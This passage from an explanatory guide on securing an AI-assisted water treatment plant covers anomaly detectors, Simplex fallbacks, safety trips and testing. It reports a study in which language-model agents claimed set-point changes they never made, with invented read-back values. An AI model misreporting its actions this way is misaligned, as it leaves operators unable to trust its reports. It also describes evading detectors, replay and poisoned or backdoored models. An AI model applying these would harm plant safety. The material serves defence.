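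None of these scores measures how soon the alarm comes, which is what the waterworks most needs to know. Point adjustment counts an alarm 50 minutes into a 56-minute overdose as a success, even though the alarm leaves the operator six minutes to respond.

### From a simulator to a real plant

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The same program added the attacks to both datasets. Each detector could raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of normal readings. The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best of the classical detectors (such as PCA) and the best neural network flagged.

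| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Linked signals moved together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Small set-point changes that look like an operator's | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

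The neural networks did much worse on the real plant than in simulation, but the classical methods mostly did not. This helps small utilities, because the classical methods are also cheaper and easier to explain. The evidence against neural networks is limited, since Blakely tested only two, against four classical detectors, and didn't tune any of them for the plant. The simulated and real processes also differ in kind, so the drop may not be due to simulation alone. Flagging 10% of disturbed readings is still useful. With a reading every 30 seconds, it produces 12 alarms in an hour, compared with an average of about one every eight hours in normal operation.

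The zeros for replay are less alarming than they look because Blakely added the replayed readings to records of normal operation, so the replay wasn't hiding any physical change. In a plant that runs steadily nearly all the time, an hour of readings from last week looks much like the current hour's.

A detector that looks for sudden changes did no better than chance when Blakely shifted linked signals by a constant amount, because the differences between successive readings stayed the same. It also gave a sensor frozen at a false value a lower anomaly score than a healthy one, since a frozen sensor has no noise. PCA detected both the shift and the frozen sensor. Two detectors that measure the same kind of change will miss some of the same anomalies, so an owner who can run two should choose ones that work differently.

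### Evading a learned detector

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied attackers who try to defeat a particular detector, which Blakely's disturbances were not designed to do. While the physical attack is under way, the attacker alters the readings before they reach the detector so that they fit the relationships it has learned.

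On WADI, an attacker who knew an autoencoder-based detector in detail cut the share of attack readings it flagged from 68% to 12% by altering four of 82 sensors. An attacker without that knowledge, who had recorded normal traffic and could alter every signal, cut the share to 31%. The second kind of attack also worked on two other types of neural network, and the researchers carried out attacks in real time on a physical testbed.

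Simple replay hid the attacks almost completely when the attacker controlled every signal. On a simulated water network with 43 signals, replaying only some of them increased alarms until the attacker controlled about 40, because the recorded readings didn't match the live ones. Erba and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to control about 95% of the signals, but in their own results from WADI, replaying as few as three well-chosen signals reduced detection.

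Signed readings would stop these attacks, as long as the device that signs them is honest.

### False alarms

The waterworks' detector takes one reading a minute, so it makes 1,440 decisions a day. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1.44 false alarms a day, or 526 a year. If the plant suffers one attack in ten years and the detector catches it, about one alarm in 5,300 is real. With 50 such detectors, the staff would face 72 false alarms a day and would soon stop investigating them.

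Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays detection by one minute. If false alarms were independent, the rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.0001% of readings, or about one false alarm in two years. The actual improvement will be smaller because false alarms tend to come in clusters, as when a dirty probe or a burst main produces many unusual readings in succession.

Combining different kinds of evidence is probably better than combining more of the same kind. *BALLAST* (2026) cites work by Menzel and colleagues at a real energy installation, where comparing network traffic with physical measurements sharply reduced false alarms. At the waterworks, an unusual chlorine residual is worth checking, but it is much more urgent if it appears ten minutes after somebody loaded a new project file.

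### Drift or attack

A detector's false-alarm rate also changes after installation. Filters clog, pumps wear, and river water changes with the seasons. This drift makes a model trained on last winter's data flag normal readings as abnormal.

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set the alarm threshold for five detectors so that 1% of the normal training readings would exceed it. On SWaT's later test data, four of the five flagged about 80% of normal readings. At the waterworks, that would mean more than 1,100 false alarms a day. The fifth, GeCo, which derives simple models of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%.

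Retraining regularly on recent data can help a detector keep up with changes in normal operation, but it can also teach the detector to treat an attack as normal. Shi and colleagues tested GDN, a neural network that learns how sensors are related, by measuring the chance that it rates a random attack reading as more suspicious than a random normal one. On SWaT, which includes a ten-hour attack, this chance was 81% with the original reference data but 77% with hourly updates, because the attack became part of the reference. Pausing updates while alarms were frequent raised it to 80%. On WADI, where normal operation had changed, updating raised it from 45% to 79%.

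Shi and colleagues found that updating an anomaly detector only where normal behaviour seemed to have shifted worked better on average than updating it always or never. However, they judged where behaviour had shifted after seeing each complete recording, which an operator on duty can't do. Their rule also didn't transfer reliably to short batches of a chemical process.

In tests by Ozbek and colleagues, adding attack readings equal to 1% of the normal training data cut the best detector's F1 from 0.881 to 0.440. PCA's F1 never fell by more than 0.045 in any of the tests. In a year of records, 1% is less than four days, and a stealthy attack could easily go unnoticed for that long.

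To tell drift from an attack that imitates it, the owner needs evidence from outside the detector, such as a hand sample, a maintenance record or a log of who connected to the PLC. The waterworks could retrain its detector once a month, using only data from periods when the daily hand samples matched the sensor readings, and run the old version alongside the new one for a few weeks. If their results differ, somebody should find out why before retiring the old version. This is slower than automatic updating and will cause some false alarms when the seasons change.

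### Monitoring the AI

A model of the tank and its chlorine shows whether the process is following its commands, but not whether the commands make sense. If an intruder at the cloud provider holds the set-point at 0.5 mg/L while the incoming water is dirty, the PLC will keep the chlorine at that level, and the difference between the measured and predicted values will be close to zero.

The owner therefore has to monitor the cloud model's inputs and outputs separately from the process.

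| Attack | Process monitor | Input monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine probe reads low | Yes, if it tracks how much chlorine the plant uses | No, 1.2 mg/L is a normal reading | No |
| Altered PLC reports false values | Only with its own wiring to the sensors | No | No |
| Readings changed between the PLC and the cloud | No | Yes, by comparing both ends | Perhaps |
| Poisoned or replaced model | No | No | Yes, if its set-points are unusual |

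A simple way to monitor inputs is for the provider to return the readings it used along with each set-point, so that a computer at the plant can compare them with the readings the PLC sent. That computer can also check that the readings are recent and within the range of the model's training data. A model trained only on water at 8°C or above may still give a confident answer for water at 2°C.

For outputs, the plant can compare each set-point with one from an engineer's simple rule and apply a cumulative sum to the difference. Suppose the rule gives 1.2 mg/L while the cloud keeps sending 1.5. With *b* = 0.1 and *T* = 1 mg/L, *S* grows by 0.2 with each set-point and passes 1 at the sixth, 75 minutes after the first. An occasional large difference wouldn't raise an alarm, and shouldn't, because the plant uses the model so that doses will sometimes differ from the rule. A persistent difference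 may mean that the model has found a better dose or that someone has tampered with the model, and an engineer has to check the water to tell which.

The plant can also keep 50 recorded tank conditions and ask the provider to run them through the model every night in a separate test. If the outputs differ from the previous night's, somebody has changed the model, whether or not the provider announced it. The test would miss a backdoor triggered by an unusual tank level unless one of the 50 conditions included that level.

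## Limiting physical harm and testing the defences

Some attacks will get past the access controls, integrity checks and detectors. The harm then depends on how far one command can move the process, what takes over from the AI, and what shuts down equipment such as a pump as a last resort. The system's owner can improve all three without knowing how an attacker will get in.

### Limits on commands

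The waterworks' PLC already accepts only set-points from 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L. A rate limit would also restrict how fast the set-point can change. If the PLC accepted changes of at most 0.1 mg/L at a time, a hostile cloud service would need eight set-points, or nearly two hours, to go from 1.2 to 2.0 mg/L. The main drawback is that an uncompromised model would be just as slow to raise the set-point when heavy rain muddies the river. Because a rise to 2.0 mg/L does little harm, the PLC could accept increases in one step and apply the rate limit only to decreases.

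An expiry time limits the harm when the service stops sending set-points. Suppose each set-point lapses after 30 minutes unless a new one arrives, and the PLC then returns to 1.2 mg/L. An attacker who sends 0.5 mg/L and cuts the connection can under-dose the water for half an hour instead of days. But the attacker could also cut the connection when the water is dirty and the model has been setting the dose at 1.8 mg/L, in which case 1.2 mg/L may be too low. The PLC can avoid this by falling back to 1.2 mg/L or the last accepted set-point, whichever is higher, so that an ordinary internet fault results only in some extra chlorine.

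Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested a fuller set of limits on a working air-drying plant in South Korea. Language-model agents could change one set-point per run. Software checked each command's range, step size, hourly and cumulative change, and the time since the last change, as well as whether a person had recently changed a setting. It refused 25 of the 61 commands in 14 runs. Fifteen were for a set-point that the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. The agents still reached the target humidity or temperature in 12 runs, so the limits allowed useful work. We can learn little about attackers from the refusals, because the researchers hadn't told the agents the limits and the agents found them by trial and error.

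Badly placed limits can cause needless interventions. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model propose new targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A safety gate ran each proposal forward 30 minutes on a copy of the simulated plant and blocked it if the result crossed any of nine limits. Of the gate's 590 interventions, 534 happened because the normal purity target lay exactly on a limit, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, the gate blocked the first proposal in all 50 runs, and every run ended there because there was no earlier target to fall back on. The equivalent mistake at the waterworks would be to set the trip at 2.0 mg/L, the highest set-point the PLC accepts.

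Rosenthal's gate helped when the model's targets drifted. In the conditions with the worst drift, it cut the 95th-percentile control error from 11.5 to 0.77. However, it accepted the early drift because each small step looked safe for the next 30 minutes. When it finally intervened, it returned to the last accepted target, which had also drifted. At the waterworks, the fallback value can't drift below 1.2 or above 2.0 mg/L.

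A check that relies on a forecast is also subject to errors in the model that produces the forecast. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant in which the AI and the software that screened its proposals used the same simulator, so an error in the simulator could affect both. Simpler checks guarantee less. In *OperAItor* (2026), the software can carry out a command that passes the basic check, but the command may still fail to prevent a protective trip.

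### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture can take control away from the AI. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that engineers can't verify, a simple controller that they can, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller needs only a verified way of maintaining or restoring safety. At the waterworks, a rule in the PLC that holds the chlorine at 1.2 mg/L could take over from the cloud model, with some loss of efficiency.

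The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose the simple controller's response to high chlorine is to stop the pump, which takes up to two minutes. At 0.05 mg/L a minute, the chlorine rises by another 0.1 mg/L in that time, so the monitor has to switch at 3.9 mg/L or lower. A lower threshold leaves more room for error but takes control from the AI more often.

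Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a rover driving along a corridor. The neural network that steered the rover ran on a part of the computer with internet access. An isolated part limited the speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as the rover approached obstacles, and stopped it if it got very close. To imitate an attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands. The isolated part slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

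Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused repeated, needless stops in a corridor about two metres wide. A person had to acknowledge each emergency stop before the network could drive again.

The network and the safe controller both used distances from the same LiDAR, so an attacker who hid an obstacle from that sensor could have hidden it from both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicate computers can share the same faults, while using different algorithms or kinds of sensor makes shared failures less likely. A simple controller that used the waterworks' existing chlorine probe would protect against a bad set-point but not against a false reading from the probe.

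### A separate safety trip

Protection against a false reading requires a trip with its own sensor and controller. In the redesigned waterworks, a colour-measuring analyser draws water through its own pipe and sends a chlorine reading to a dedicated controller every five minutes. If the reading reaches 3.0 mg/L, the controller cuts power to the dosing pump, so the pump stops even if the PLC is still signalling it to run. If five minutes pass before the next reading and the pump takes another minute to stop, the chlorine reaches at most 3.3 mg/L.

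This changes the minimal cut sets. R is again a false low reading at the PLC's sensor, F an altered project file, C a false cloud set-point and L a defeated PLC limit, but T now stands for anything that stops the separate trip from working. The loss requires

(R or F or (C and L)) and T,

which expands to

(R and T) or (F and T) or (C and L and T).

| Route to water above 4.0 mg/L | Successes needed, original design | Successes needed, separate trip |
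|---|---|---|
| False low chlorine reading | 1 | 2 |
| Altered project file | 1 | 2 |
| False cloud set-point | 3 | 3 |

An attacker coming through the cloud must still succeed at three steps, but succeeding at all three is harder because the limit and the trip are no longer in the same project file.

A shared engineering computer would undo much of this gain. If one laptop can program both the PLC and the trip's controller, an intruder on it can alter the project file and disable the trip. The compromised laptop is then a cut set of size 1, and the cut set sizes become 1, 2, 2 and 3. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* tells owners who suspect an intrusion to check connected workstations, displays and modems as well as PLCs, and to reimage any that the intruders reached.

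The owner could keep a second laptop for the trip in a locked cabinet, or choose a trip with no program to alter, such as a relay that opens when the analyser's signal passes a fixed level. A programmable trip controller shouldn't have a network connection, because the Triton intruders targeted safety controllers that were already separate from ordinary control.

Maintenance can also defeat the separation. A technician who calibrates both instruments with the same mislabelled test solution may make both read low. If somebody bypasses the trip for repairs and forgets to restore it, T has already happened, and an attacker needs only one or two further successes.

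A false trip stops chlorination. Suppose the tank holds 200 m³, with 240 m³ of unchlorinated water flowing in and the same amount flowing out each hour. If the water mixes well and chlorine decay is negligible, the concentration *t* hours after the pump stops is

1.2 × e^(−240*t*/200) mg/L.

It falls to 0.5 mg/L in about 44 minutes. In that time somebody has to notice the alarm, test the water by hand and restart the pump. A plant with nobody on duty at night might close the tank's outlet automatically instead, but a false trip could then leave customers without water.

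### What a hostile cloud service can still do

The separate trip stops the pump at 3.0 mg/L. This removes one dangerous combination, in which the set-point is 2.0 mg/L and the chlorine sensor reads slightly more than 2.0 mg/L too low. However, a hostile service can use the same sensor error to trigger the trip. Staff must then restart dosing before the chlorine gets too low.

Even with accurate sensors, the service can waste chlorine. Keeping the water at 2.0 instead of 1.2 mg/L uses an extra 192 g an hour, or 4.6 kg a day, and customers may complain about the taste. Under-dosing in dirty water is more dangerous, and neither the expiry time nor the trip will prevent it.

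A narrower range would help, but a permanent minimum of 1.0 mg/L would waste chlorine whenever the water was clean. The PLC could instead raise the minimum when a meter at the plant's intake detects cloudy water. The cloud service then couldn't choose a very low dose on the days when a low dose is most dangerous, provided the service's operator can't also falsify the meter's readings. A false reading of cloudy water would waste some chlorine.

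### Returning to conventional or manual control

CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs become unreliable. They also want safety and incident procedures to explain how to bypass or replace the AI. At the waterworks, these procedures could work alongside the automatic controls as follows.

| Control | Trigger | Response | Cost of a false trigger |
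|---|---|---|---|
| Range and rate limits | A set-point is outside the range or falls too fast | The PLC keeps the previous set-point | Slower adjustment |
| Expiry time | No valid set-point for 30 minutes | The PLC uses the higher of 1.2 mg/L and the last accepted value | Some extra chlorine |
| Simplex switch | Set-points differ persistently from an engineer's simple rule | The PLC holds 1.2 mg/L until a person restores the cloud service | Loss of the model's savings, or too low a dose in dirty water |
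| Separate trip | The trip's analyser reads 3.0 mg/L | The trip controller cuts the pump's power | Under-dosing after about 44 minutes |
| Manual control | Staff have reason to doubt the PLC or its sensor | Staff test the water and adjust the pump by hand | About eight hours of work a day |

The last figure assumes a ten-minute test every half-hour. Running the plant by hand for one shift every few months would keep operators in practice and reveal missing tools or out-of-date instructions.

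### Human approval

CISA and its partners favour keeping a person in the loop. They argue that operators can supply context, catch errors and keep up skills they will need in an emergency. These benefits are real, but they depend on an operator who has evidence, time to examine it and the willingness to disagree with the machine's output.

People often don't disagree with automated outputs when they should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on these outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

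*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested professional pilots choosing an airport. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which was running out of capacity. Without AI support, one of eight pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic. With a recommendation, six of eight did. With two other forms of AI support, four of eight and three of eight did. Each group had only eight pilots, and the confidence interval for the sixfold increase runs from 0.92 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

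*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a wider review, is more encouraging. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, whereas many of the others used online workers with no stake in the outcome. An operator who knows the plant may therefore be a better check than most laboratory results imply. But expertise is not a dependable defence, since the pilots were experts too.

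The EU's AI Act addresses the problem only indirectly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a warning about the bias doesn't give the operator an independent chlorine reading.

Even a sceptical operator can't catch a bad dose that looks right on a falsified display, and an AI can mislead the operator without an intruder's help. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, agents reported set-point changes they hadn't made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. An approval screen should therefore take its values directly from the equipment, and operators should also check a hand sample for important decisions.

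An operator can't carefully check 96 set-points a day, so automatic limits are better suited to routine ones. Human approval is more useful for rare decisions, such as restarting after a trip, widening the permitted range or putting a new model in charge. Operators could write down their own choice before seeing the AI's, as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) had people do in an experiment on identifying aircraft. At a plant, these records would show how often operators abandon their own judgement, though writing it down first may not be enough alone to stop them.

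### Connecting each scenario to a test

A threat model that lists a control for every scenario is only a plan, so each control needs a test with a result that somebody can check. The following tests cover the main waterworks scenarios.

| Scenario | Control | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| False low chlorine reading | Separate trip | Give the PLC a false reading of 0.9 mg/L and the trip's analyser a sample at 3.5 mg/L | The pump loses power within six minutes |
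| Altered project file | Separate trip | On a spare PLC with a simulated tank, load a program that never stops dosing | The simulated chlorine stays below 4.0 mg/L |
| False cloud set-point | Command limits | Send 5.0 mg/L, an expired message and a sudden drop to 0.5 mg/L | The PLC rejects all three |
| Silent cloud service | Expiry time | Disconnect the cloud | The PLC falls back after 30 minutes |
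| Compromised engineering laptop | Separate computer for the trip | Try to reach the trip's controller from the PLC laptop | No connection exists |

Staff should close the chlorine supply before testing the working pump, so that a failed test can't contaminate the water.

Advisory AA26-097A recommends a similar routine for security tools. The owner picks an attack technique from the advisory, matches it to the relevant defences, tests them, studies the results and adjusts them. The advisory also recommends continual testing in production. That makes sense for a detector, which staff can test with harmless traffic, but tests that alter control logic belong on a spare PLC.

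The trip needs repeated tests because it is dormant on most days. If it develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average and is tested every month, a fault goes unnoticed for half a month on average, so the trip is unavailable about 0.4% of the time. With a yearly test, the figure is 5%. These figures cover only random faults, whereas an attacker could disable the trip the day after a test.

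### From simulation to the working plant

CISA and its partners recommend starting on test infrastructure, then moving to more realistic equipment, and entering production only after enough testing. An intermediate step is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real control equipment operates a simulated process. The waterworks could connect a real PLC and trip controller to a simulated tank, then repeat the most dangerous scenarios without chlorine.

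A study of a small delivery robot shows why the later, more realistic tests matter. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used a Simplex system to keep the robot within 1 m of its path. A monitor predicted the robot's position a short time ahead and switched to a backup controller if the robot might not be able to recover from there. In 4,000 idealised simulations with deliberate steering faults, looking ahead by 0.05 seconds was always enough, but a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise required about 0.5 seconds.

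The researchers then injected faults into the physical robot on circular tracks. These are the combined results for three track curvatures and three arrangements of backup controllers.

| Look-ahead | Times a backup took over | Safety violations | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

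The design that had passed every idealised simulation failed badly on the real robot. All three violations at 0.50 seconds came from the arrangement that could switch between two backup controllers, while the arrangements with one backup had none. Having two backups made recovery faster in some simulations, but it added another switch that could go wrong.

Despite the perfect result at 0.75 seconds, the true failure rate may be above zero. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, or about 4% for 70 trials. The robot's trials weren't fully independent, and an attacker could look for conditions that none of them covered.

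For the first month of supervised production at the waterworks, the PLC could hold its own set-point while staff compare the cloud model's recommendations with hand samples. For the second month, the PLC could accept set-points from 1.0 to 1.4 mg/L, after which the owner could allow the full range. Each stage should have a written condition for returning to the previous one, such as two hand samples that disagree with the sensor by more than 0.3 mg/L.

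### Rehearsing failure and attack

A rehearsal of cloud failure should include people as well as equipment. Staff could disconnect the service on a quiet weekday, check that the PLC falls back after 30 minutes and record how long people take to notice. They should also contact the provider, run for a full day without the model and watch the reconnection, because a backlog of old set-points might arrive then. A later rehearsal at night would test whether the person on call has the right login and telephone numbers.

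An attack exercise uses an independent team, often called a red team, to look for attack routes the designers missed. The SWaT Security Showdown was an exercise of this kind, held at the water treatment testbed in Singapore. According to *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017), six teams took part in the two-day live event in July 2016. Each team had a working day to inspect the plant and then three hours to attack it. The organisers used the event to compare detection systems, including some developed at the host university.

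The designers of the detectors didn't control the attackers in the hackfest, which is an advantage over replaying old attacks. But *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) explains that defenders only raised alarms and didn't intervene in the process, so a high detection score would not show that a plant could prevent the physical loss. The waterworks' exercise should therefore record the highest chlorine concentration in the simulated tank as well as the time of the first alarm.

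*Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) says that the SWaT testbed can produce 5 gallons of treated water a minute, or about 1.1 m³ an hour. The fictional waterworks supplies roughly 200 times as much, so an attack or alarm that takes five minutes at one plant may take much more or less time at the other. The owner can reuse the attack ideas but needs to measure the timing again.

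The test report should list what was not tested and why. The waterworks might have no results for radio interference at the real probe, an attack on both chlorine instruments at once, or a break-in at the cloud provider, which may have refused permission for that test. The owner can still reduce the danger from an untested scenario with limits and a separate trip, but should not mark it as tested.

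### When to revise the threat model

A new AI model requires new tests of its outputs, even if the provider calls it a minor update. The team should also check whether the model accepts new kinds of input, such as operators' notes, which would expose it to prompt injection. A new connection, such as a contractor's modem or a link from the trip's analyser to the office network, requires a new drawing and a fresh calculation of the cut sets.

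A new attack report may change feasibility scores or add a scenario. When the July update of AA26-097A added more makes of PLC and described altered reusable code blocks, owners of those controllers had reason to revisit their threat models that week. Changes to the plant, such as a larger dosing pump, a smaller tank or a trip that failed its last test, are also reasons to revisit the model. A yearly review can catch changes that nobody reported.

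### Judging another team's threat model

A reviewer can learn a lot from a few questions:

1. Does the model name physical losses, with numbers where possible?
2. Does the drawing include the physical process, every sensor that the safety trip uses and every computer that can reprogram a controller?
3. Which single success causes a loss, and which supposedly separate protections share a sensor, computer, power supply or technician?
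4. What can the AI do while obeying every limit?
5. What happens if the AI service stops responding, and when did somebody last test that?
6. Which independent evidence can an operator use if the display is false?
7. Where is the test result for each important control, and what did the team leave untested?
8. Who will update the model, and which changes require an update?
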